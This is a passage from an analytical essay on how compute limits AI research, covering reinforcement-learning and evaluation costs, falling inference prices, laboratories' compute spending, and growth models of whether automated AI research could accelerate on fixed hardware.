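The shares are very different when a developer teaches a base model to reason. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 95,900 chip-hours, of which 68,500 went to rollouts averaging over 10,000 tokens. Post-training this model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the version that answers without long reasoning, and rollouts used 87% of that energy. The chips that updated the model spent about three quarters of their time waiting for rollouts. If the updates used all the text the model wrote, each generating chip produced about 270,000 tokens an hour. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, that is around $9 per million tokens, so the $5 in the invented trial is a low estimate.

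In smaller projects, the split depends heavily on where the developer starts. For the two Cantonese models, the long reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, against 327 for continued pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training combined. By contrast, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), about a model for Indian languages, reports only 763 chip-hours for its released reinforcement-learning run, against about 25,000 for the main phase of continued pre-training and 17,000 for fine-tuning. Its figures exclude tests, ablations and discarded runs, which accounted for over 90% of OLMo 3's reinforcement-learning compute.

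One experiment can also contain several full runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a reinforcement-learning run on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 256 H100s for about 44 hours. Comparing six settings took about 67,600 chip-hours, nearly as many as OLMo 3's developers used for the rollouts of their largest reasoning model.

None of these projects is at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues list as one of the biggest unknowns how laboratories divide their spending between experiments, staff, data and the inference that AI systems use to do research. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives one reason to expect a larger role for rollouts at the frontier. For a given model size, a small budget was best spent mostly on pre-training, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew.

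### How many attempts a comparison needs

Agents do not succeed every time, so researchers have to run both the old and the new version many times to tell a real improvement from luck. The usual formula for the number of independent attempts per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the old version succeeds on 50% of attempts and the new one on 52%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800.

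The number of attempts grows with the inverse square of the difference. The last column uses a price of $1.43 per attempt. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass of a frontier model through the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 in June 2026.

| Success rates | Attempts per version | Price of testing both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | $1,100 |
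| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | $4,500 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | $28,000 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | $112,000 |

A laboratory can reduce the number of attempts it needs by giving both versions the same tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 50%, but comparing the versions task by task removes the noise from differences in difficulty, so about 3,500 attempts per version are enough. The result then applies only to those tasks and may not carry over to others.

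Public comparisons often fall short of these numbers. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined seven agent benchmarks and identified the best agent at each price. In 27 of the 35 steps from one of these agents to a more expensive and apparently more accurate one, the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What agent benchmarks cost

Benchmarks vary widely in price. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tests agents from different developers under the same conditions. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800, and the study's 242 runs cost about $46,000 in total. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run of one benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829, and that repeating the leaderboard's original $40,000 round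 eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000.

These are list prices that include the provider's profit, so a laboratory testing its own model pays less. Even $28,000 is small compared with the tens of millions that a frontier training run costs. The cost becomes large if automated researchers produce many ideas with small effects. Testing a thousand of them at the two-point level would cost about $28 million at these prices, excluding training.

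The compute used by tests of research ability is harder to reduce because the agent has to train models during the test. MLE-Bench sets 75 machine-learning competitions and gives the agent 24 hours on one chip for each, so a single pass takes 1,800 chip-hours. Better training algorithms would help, but an agent given a faster method might use the full 24 hours to train a better model.

### Falling prices and more expensive frontier tests

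Hans Gundlach, who led the study of scale-dependent gains, has also measured how the price of inference changes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks on many models between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model they multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest price on the market at the time. They then fitted the equation

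log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × score + *β*₂ × date,

in which *β*₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval | Same estimate for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× |
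| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 1.6× |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall 5–10× a year. Their estimate for programming is based on only 13 price points, and its uncertainty interval includes no fall. The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell about 31× a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7× for the lowest.

Part of the fall comes from competition between providers and from cheaper hardware. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with public weights, which any provider can offer, and corrected for hardware. This left the earlier figure of about 3× a year. Their hardware correction may be slightly too large. They divided by 1.43, but the Epoch AI trend they cite is a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead leaves about 3.5×.

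Over the same period, the price of running a benchmark on the best model available rose 3–18× a year, as these models became larger and wrote longer answers. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold but one more point on the test takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best score costs ten times as much. Higher spending was associated with about half of the improvement among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, and with much less of it on the other two benchmarks. The 3–18× range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

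If a laboratory's evaluation budget pays for 100 runs of a benchmark this year, the same budget next year would pay for 500 to 1,000 runs with a model as good as this year's, but only 6 to 33 runs with the new best model. The first range is for a fixed level of capability and the second is for one that moves with the frontier, which is also the difference between fixed-capability and near-frontier experiments. In a July note, METR (2026) makes the corresponding distinction for measuring models, between the spending an agent needs to reach a fixed score and the score it reaches when spending is very high.

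For near-frontier experiments, this is worse than the zero pass-through implied by Whitfill and Wu's cancellation, because the number of tests falls. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that rising evaluation costs probably go along with rising reinforcement learning costs, which would slow the cycle of changing a model and testing it. A laboratory could test its best model with shorter answers or an easier benchmark, but it would then risk missing what the model can do.

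That risk is greatest for long tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents with token budgets of different sizes. No model completed a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a small token budget can hide the improvement that researchers are trying to measure.

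AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task twice as long therefore needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or grows about sixfold a year. If researchers keep testing at that limit, the tokens per attempt would grow by a factor of 3.5 to 6 each year. On fixed hardware, frontier training runs stop growing, but the tasks in frontier evaluations could still get longer.

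### How much laboratories can save

Inference gets more efficient too. If the compute needed for training and for rollouts both fall about 3× a year at a fixed capability, the 80/20 experiment keeps its proportions and its total compute also falls about 3× a year. The 5× ceiling matters only to the extent that training compute falls faster than inference compute. Estimates of the yearly declines are too uncertain to show which is falling faster.

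Some of the largest savings come from removing waiting time. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that updating the model's weights while it was still generating rollouts, instead of stopping every chip after each step, made training up to four times faster on the same hardware. Morrison and colleagues report that, even with this saving, generating the rollouts took about eight times as long as the matching updates. Speculative decoding lets a faster model propose the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. This made training 1.7–2.1× faster in one of the systems that Gholipour and colleagues surveyed.

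Researchers can also skip rollouts that teach the model nothing. In a common method, the training process compares the attempts at a task with one another, so it learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. If a model solves a task with probability *p* and makes *G* attempts, the chance of that is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is under 1% at *p* = 0.5 but 43% at *p* = 0.9. One filter that avoids tasks likely to give such uniform results cut the number of rollouts by up to 3.35× with almost the same final score, and made overall training about twice as fast. As a model improves, more tasks become too easy, so the laboratory has to keep finding harder ones, which often need longer attempts.

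These gains do not simply multiply when techniques are combined. A fast draft model proposes good tokens only while it stays close to the main model, which is harder when the main model changes during generation. Gholipour and colleagues found that the gain from adding one technique to another had been measured for only 2 of the 21 possible pairs of technique families. For 67 of the 80 methods they compared, the reported gain was either faster execution or less work for the same learning, but not both, so the overall savings from most of them are unknown.

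Using small proxy models saves more compute, if the results carry over to larger ones. Reinforcement learning for OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took 9,760 chip-hours, about a tenth of what the larger model took. Stopping trials early may also save compute while keeping much of the information. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the early part of training produced a disproportionate share of the improvement. But a method that leads early can fall behind later, as in the crossing curves of small and large pre-training runs.

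Evaluations can stop early too. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on past runs by other agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and ended a run as soon as either made a high-confidence prediction. On SWE-bench Verified this stopped about 35% of the runs early and saved 26% of the steps. It also changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 points on average. That is a serious error when comparing two versions of an agent that differ by two points, unless it affects both equally. On two other benchmarks the saving was between 13% and 25%.

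A trained grader can replace part of a long test. In reinforcement learning, the grader takes negligible time to score a finished attempt, but the model still has to write the attempt. The saving is larger when the test itself involves running experiments. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per agent. A version that grades the code without running it costs about $4,200, but it doesn't test whether the code produces the paper's results, which is often what a laboratory most wants to know about an AI researcher.

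Researchers have been most successful at shortening older benchmarks, in which a model gives a single answer to each question. They can cut the compute for some of these by 100–200× and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best method that Hugging Face describes keeps only tasks of middling difficulty and cuts compute by 2–3.5×. Adding early stopping might raise the reduction to 4.7× if the two savings multiplied fully. Longer tasks would offset that saving in about a year at the growth rate that AISI's figures imply.

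## What laboratories have done with the compute they saved

Laboratories have kept buying chips as their algorithms have improved, which may mean that better algorithms have not loosened the compute limit on research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4× a year. Both figures include the cost of serving customers. A laboratory that tripled its research chips in a year while its algorithms became 3× as efficient could run nine times as many fixed-capability experiments. Yet in September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* still called compute a "gating factor" for progress.

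### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

The estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute is based on press reports of leaked accounts. According to these reports, in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the $1 billion was half of a cost spread over two years, and added the full $2 billion to the $3 billion for training. It estimated that the final training runs of the released models accounted for about $500 million of this $5 billion, and counted the other $4.5 billion as experiments and other research.

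The $500 million is the less certain of the two numbers. Most of it is the cost of GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimated from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rent ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, so the final runs' share could be from about 5% to 25%. The amortisation assumption matters less. If OpenAI spread its research compute over four years instead of two, the share would be 7%. The accounts date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter.

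Whitfill and Wu seem to have taken their 1:3 ratio of research to training compute from the same accounts, accepting the $1 billion and $3 billion figures at face value. Epoch added the two together because OpenAI has not explained how it distinguishes training from research.

### Two smaller companies

In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the cost of training the models the companies published. To convert each model's training FLOP into dollars, they assumed a utilisation of mostly 15–35% of peak for pre-training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They matched each year's spending with models released a quarter later.

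| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

A final run here includes the pre-training and post-training of a released model. The remainder covers everything else, including small trials, large tests before a run, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, so it is an upper limit on experiment compute in the strict sense. It is also a share of spending, not of FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP instead of 10%.

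Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders or train on their models' outputs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not fit it at all. MiniMax's higher share of compute spending on final training runs depends on one uncertain estimate for a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, although that is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the experiments behind those models.

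OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times the size of either of the others, yet it still spent most of it on things other than final runs. The near-frontier view predicts this, because it holds that experiments have to grow along with final runs. But the same pattern would appear if companies had many good uses for research chips at any scale, and three companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

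### Why cheaper compute can raise spending

Economists call the extra use of a resource after it becomes cheaper or more efficient the rebound effect. After the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, many commentators expected demand for AI chips to fall, because V3 had matched Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute usual for such models. An Epoch AI essay argued that demand would rise instead. Many people who agreed cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it, but the essay described the analogy as misleading. In most energy markets today the rebound is too weak to raise total use, and better fuel economy in cars mainly saves fuel, although more efficient use of water has often increased consumption.

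The condition that decides the matter is the elasticity of substitution, this time between AI and everything else that people buy. Spending on AI relative to other goods changes in proportion to

*p*^(1 − σ),

where *p* is the price of a given amount of AI. With σ above 1, a lower price raises the share of spending that goes to AI, and with σ below 1 it lowers the share. The table shows what happens when better algorithms cut the price to a third.

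| σ | AI used, relative to other goods | Spending on AI, relative to other goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 0.6× |
| 1 | 3× | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 5.2× | 1.7× |
| 2 | 9× | 3× |

The cost of general computing fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, then declined as a share even though computing kept getting cheaper. The essay attributes this decline to saturation, since a person gains little from a second mobile phone. It predicts that AI will avoid saturation for longer if AI systems can replace human labour in many occupations, but that compute spending would fall if progress stalled near the level of today's chatbots.

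The essay also distinguishes two reasons for the rise. Better algorithms make each large training run more valuable (the performance effect), and they let customers afford more and better AI services (the substitution effect). Distillation has little performance effect, so it gives a laboratory little reason to enlarge its frontier run.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%, and that other changes had made token generation over 15% more efficient, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. OpenAI used the gains to produce more output, and its own post has a section headed "More work becomes worth doing".

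The essay's empirical argument is weaker than its theory. AI compute spending grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly, and the essay treats this as flatly contradicting the idea that efficiency lowers spending. But revenue, investors' expectations and competition also pushed spending up, and nobody knows how much laboratories would have spent if their algorithms had not improved.

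### What a laboratory's purchases reveal

The same condition applies inside a laboratory, where experiments take the place of AI and researchers take the place of other goods. But compute's growing share of research budgets is consistent with either side of the argument, depending on which experiments are counted, as Whitfill and Wu's two opposite estimates showed.

Purchases are also weak evidence of how tightly compute limits research. A company will rent a chip at $2 an hour, and describe compute as valuable, whether the next experiment is worth $3 an hour to it or $300. In the first case, the laboratory has many modest uses for compute and could lose some of its chips without much harm. In the second, the shortage is badly holding back its research.

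A better test would be to ask researchers what they would give up to get compute. OpenAI did something close to this in its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), by asking staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute in one question and 40% of its headcount in another. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), 101 people took part.

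If losing 30% of compute hurts a team as much as losing 40% of its people, compute matters somewhat more than staff. In Davidson's formula with ρ = −0.4, those answers imply a weight on compute of about 0.6 instead of 0.5, which lowers the ceiling on the pace of research from 5.7× to about 3.6×. People who keep their agents can cover for missing colleagues, so the answers probably understate the combined value of human and automated labour. The figure is only suggestive for that reason, and because the answers don't measure how the value of compute would change if labour became a thousand times more abundant.

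### A smaller final run and a larger research budget

GPT-5 is the clearest case in which a laboratory may have used an efficiency gain to reduce the compute it needed. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had trained each main version of GPT with roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

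Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models changed this by letting them cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that uses the new methods, with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, matches an older one with $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. The cost of the final run falls from $202 million to $22 million.

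OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI wanted to apply the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 but lacked the time and the experiment compute. Larger models take more compute to run in the environments used for post-training, so each trial would have taken more too. OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals, with Anthropic's models ahead at coding, and good post-training data was scarce.

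In Whitfill and Wu's terms, the research budget grew 1.8× while the final run shrank. If GPT-5's final run cost half as much as GPT-4.5's, the number of experiments of that size that OpenAI could afford rose about 3.6×. Epoch still named experiment compute as one of OpenAI's constraints. Perhaps OpenAI wanted to know how the new methods would behave on a larger model than the one it released, so the useful size of an experiment did not shrink with the final run. Whitfill and Wu's formula cannot represent a laboratory preparing for a bigger run later, because it ties the size of useful experiments to the current frontier run.

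Epoch expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon stop being a small part of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later published its models' pre-training losses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that, apart from GPT-4.5, the losses barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved again from GPT-5.3. The improvement could reflect a return to larger pre-training runs, but better algorithms and data also lower the loss.

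### An accidental test in August 2026

In August 2026, chips at OpenAI suddenly became free for other work. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number running it on other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85% of the fall.

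Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and that total use dropped by only about 2%. Researchers therefore had other experiments worth running within days, mostly on weaker models. OpenAI's report doesn't include waiting times, so this is the closest it comes to showing that experiments were queued.

It supports the view that experiments below the frontier have value, but it doesn't show how much. A laboratory will use idle chips for almost anything, and the replacement experiments may have taught researchers much less than the ones they displaced. The displaced work was also unusual. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips allotted to Astra-class reinforcement learning were used to test new safety and security measures.

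OpenAI also reports that in August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. By then its researchers had more capable agents and much more compute, and the company does not try to separate the effects of the two.

### Agents that compete for the same chips

Coding agents are a use of research compute that hardly existed in 2024. At OpenAI, the median user in the research department generated 56 times as many tokens with Codex, its coding agent, in June 2026 as in November 2025. Token counts measure text rather than compute, so the agents' share of research compute may have grown faster or more slowly. By October the median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day at list prices, about four times the mid-August figure, and the top tenth by usage each used at least $23,000 a day.

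From those two points, average use must have been at least $3,260 per researcher per day. For every thousand researchers, that is about $0.8 billion over 250 working days, which is small compared with a $50 billion compute budget, and the chips cost OpenAI less than the list price. But two more fourfold increases would bring the total to $13 billion. Agents would then be using a large amount of compute that could otherwise run experiments, as in the earlier example where automated researchers used half of the compute.

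### What Anthropic has disclosed

Evidence from Anthropic is harder to use because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

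The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises the conclusions that METR could publish. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress.

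Training compute is only a small part of research compute, though, and Anthropic may have expanded the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong reason to, since faster researchers produce more ideas to test. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour and *K* is research compute. If AI doubles effective labour, progress becomes 1.46× as fast. If the laboratory also doubles its research compute to keep pace, progress becomes twice as fast, and AI alone accounts for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli reaches a similar figure for Anthropic, below 50% instead of METR's 80%.

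He argues from Anthropic's incentives and does not show what the company did with its chips. Mowshowitz quotes a comment from a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who instead emphasized gains in compute efficiency, calling them "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research. Both accounts can be right if Anthropic reduced the compute its experiments needed and also bought more chips to run them.

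## Whether the feedback can sustain acceleration on fixed hardware

Laboratories have kept buying chips while their algorithms improved, so researchers cannot tell from past progress whether software would keep improving at an accelerating rate without new hardware. They study the question with growth models, in which better algorithms give a laboratory more automated researchers and perhaps experiments that need less compute, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates only if the gains in research capacity outweigh the increasing difficulty.

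### Adding cheaper experiments to a growth model

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ,

where *F* is a production function like Davidson's, which combines research compute *K* and labour *L* into research effort, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for the waste that occurs when many researchers work in parallel. Together they give the returns to software research, *r* = λ/(1 − φ).

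Whitfill and Wu then suppose that someone invents an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. A laboratory can run a number of copies proportional to *A* times its inference compute, so if its algorithms become twice as efficient while its chips and human staff stay the same, it has twice as many automated researchers.

Whether progress accelerates now depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1. If σ is 1, the fixed compute limits part of the gain, and progress accelerates only if (1 − γ) × *r* > 1, where γ is the weight on compute. If σ is below 1, the limited compute for experiments constrains research, and progress accelerates only if φ is above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant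 number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any automation.

The last condition is strict because it assumes that a fixed supply of chips allows only a fixed number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model has no pass-through from algorithmic efficiency to experiments, but replacing *K* with the number of useful experiments, *K* × *A*^η, adds one. When σ is below 1 and labour is abundant, research effort grows in proportion to the number of experiments, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(φ − 1 + ηλ). That rate rises as *A* rises if η × *r* is above 1. When σ is 1, labour and experiments each contribute according to their weights.

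| Compute and labour | Condition with a fixed number of experiments | Condition with pass-through η | Value η must exceed if *r* = 1.2 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ < 1) | φ > 1 | η × *r* > 1 | 0.83 |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | (1 − γ) × *r* > 1 | *r* × [(1 − γ) + γη] > 1 | 0.67 |
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | *r* > 1 | *r* > 1 | None |

If *r* is 1.2, the first two rows would rule out acceleration with no pass-through and allow it with a pass-through of 1. The rough value of 0.44 from the small-run experiments by Gundlach and colleagues is too low for acceleration in either row, because *r* would then have to be above 2.3 for complements and above 1.4 for the intermediate case.

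### How long a speed-up lasts

A laboratory that fails these conditions can still progress much faster than today for a while. Suppose automation has raised its pace to a ceiling of eight times today's, algorithms now improve 3× a year, and *r* is 1.2 with λ = 1 and σ below 1. Each tenfold gain in *A* then multiplies the pace by 10^(η − 0.83).

| η | Pace after each tenfold gain | Time to the first tenfold gain | Gain in the first year | Pace after one year, relative to today |
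|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47× | 2.6 months | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 0.44 | 0.40× | 5.1 months | 45× | 1.8× |
| 0 | 0.15× | 9.5 months | 13× | About 1× |

Today a tenfold gain takes about two years. With η at 1, the formula gives infinite progress after about eight months, so some other limit would have to stop the acceleration before then. In its first year, the laboratory makes about three and a half years of normal software progress with η at 0.44 and a little over two with η at 0, but by the end of that year most or all of the speed-up has gone.

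The decline is gentler if σ is 1. With γ at 0.5, each tenfold gain multiplies the pace by 0.77 when η is 0.44 and by 0.46 when η is 0. A lower λ also makes the changes more gradual without altering their direction. With λ at 0.6, the three factors in the table become 1.26, 0.58 and 0.32.

The pass-through can also fall as algorithms improve. The laboratory that needed ten small trials and one near-frontier test for each idea initially spends two thirds of its compute on the small trials. So its pass-through for a slight improvement in algorithms is 0.67, which is at the threshold in the intermediate case. After a tenfold gain, the small trials take only a sixth of the compute, and the pass-through is 0.17. A laboratory can therefore start out accelerating and lose the ability to do so within one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic gain.

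### Counting cheaper experiments only once

These conditions require a value of *r* estimated with research effort measured in experiments. Historical estimates usually measure effort in researchers or raw compute. If experiments came to need less compute during the period an estimate covers, the estimate already includes that benefit, and a forecaster who adds η to it counts the same gain twice.

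Suppose that experiments were the scarce input over some period, and that research compute and algorithmic efficiency both grew tenfold. The return measured against raw compute is then 1. But with a pass-through η of 0.44, the number of experiments grew about 28-fold, so the return per experiment, *r*, is only about 0.69. The correct value of η × *r* is therefore about 0.3, whereas the raw-compute return would give 0.44.

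A more general result holds if σ is below 1 and experiments were scarce throughout. Let *r*′ be the return measured in raw compute. The return per experiment is then *r*′/(1 + η*r*′), and η times this is always below 1, however large *r*′ is. This is because, if efficiency grew steadily only while compute was also growing, reducing the compute needed per experiment was not enough to sustain that growth by itself. The result would not hold if researchers, rather than experiments, had been the scarce input, since historical data would then be weak evidence of the value of extra experiments.

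The same caution applies to the intermediate case. If a return of 1.2 comes from data on researchers and raw compute, multiplying it by the labour weight of 0.5 gives 0.6, with no further η to add. If the 1.2 comes from data on researchers alone, it may already include the labour weight as well as η.

### Published values of *r*

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates of *r* are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues think the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they add that this evidence relies on limited data and stylised models. They also treat compute as a separate question, so their conclusion does not cover the case where experiments are scarce.

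Davidson and Houlden explain their estimate step by step, which makes it easier to see how much of it depends on judgement. They start from image recognition research, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled, and then adjust that figure.

| Step | *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms also allow more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
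| Post-training, prompting and scaffolding add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get access to larger hardware, which used to open up new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can fully automate research | 1.2 |

The fifth row has the best evidence. Davidson and Houlden multiply *r* by 9/16, the ratio of Epoch's nine-month estimate of the doubling time to the 16 months that OpenAI measured at a fixed level of performance. The fourth row is a judgement, because they do not calculate the size of the cut. They note that near-frontier experiments did not become more plentiful as compute grew, which suggests a small cut, and that post-training depends less on experiments. If they had lowered *r* from 4 to 2 rather than to 3, the remaining steps would have taken it to about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

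Their *r* of 1.2 has the same value as the *r* in the tables above but a different meaning. They assume that σ is 1 and give labour a weight of 0.5. Their *r* is the return to labour alone, so it already includes that weight and should be compared directly with 1. Multiplying it by 0.5 again would lead to the wrong conclusion that progress must slow down. Adding a pass-through would count past reductions in the compute needed for experiments twice, because the original data had no separate measure of experiments.

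Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6. Their range is 1 to 2 when they count only improvements in how efficiently a model runs, not in its capability. This narrower count avoids the most speculative step in the table. Eth and Davidson's range was 0.5 to 2. All three ranges are consistent with the feedback sustaining acceleration or failing to.

### What the simulations add

Davidson and Houlden use their estimate to simulate what happens on fixed compute after AI fully automates research, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The main parameters are the initial speed-up in software progress, the initial value of *r*, and the distance to the limits of software, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. As software approaches those limits, *r* falls steadily to zero.

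Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of the initial speed-up. Surveyed researchers gave overall figures that imply about 10×, but gave 28× when asked about each source of speed-up separately. A simple production function gives 15×, roughly the product of 5.5× from thinking faster and 2.8× from having more researchers in parallel. Davidson and Houlden chose a deliberately cautious range of 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×.

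They find a 57% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance that it would compress at least ten. They assume software and hardware have each produced half of recent progress, so fitting three years of AI progress into one year requires six years' worth of software progress. The chances of fitting the same gains into four months are 41% and 12%.

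Most of the one-year result comes from the initial speed-up. If the pace stayed constant afterwards, three years of progress in one year would need a speed-up above 6×, and ten years would need one above 20×. The probability of each follows directly from the range Davidson and Houlden chose.

| Outcome | Davidson and Houlden's simulation | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
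| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

For the one-year outcomes, the simulations in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it slows. Feedback matters more for the four-month outcomes. It raises the chance of three years of progress from 21% to 41%, and within Davidson and Houlden's range of initial speed-ups, only a rising pace can produce ten years of progress. The constant-pace column contains no acceleration, but it still contains some feedback, since growing AI labour has to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

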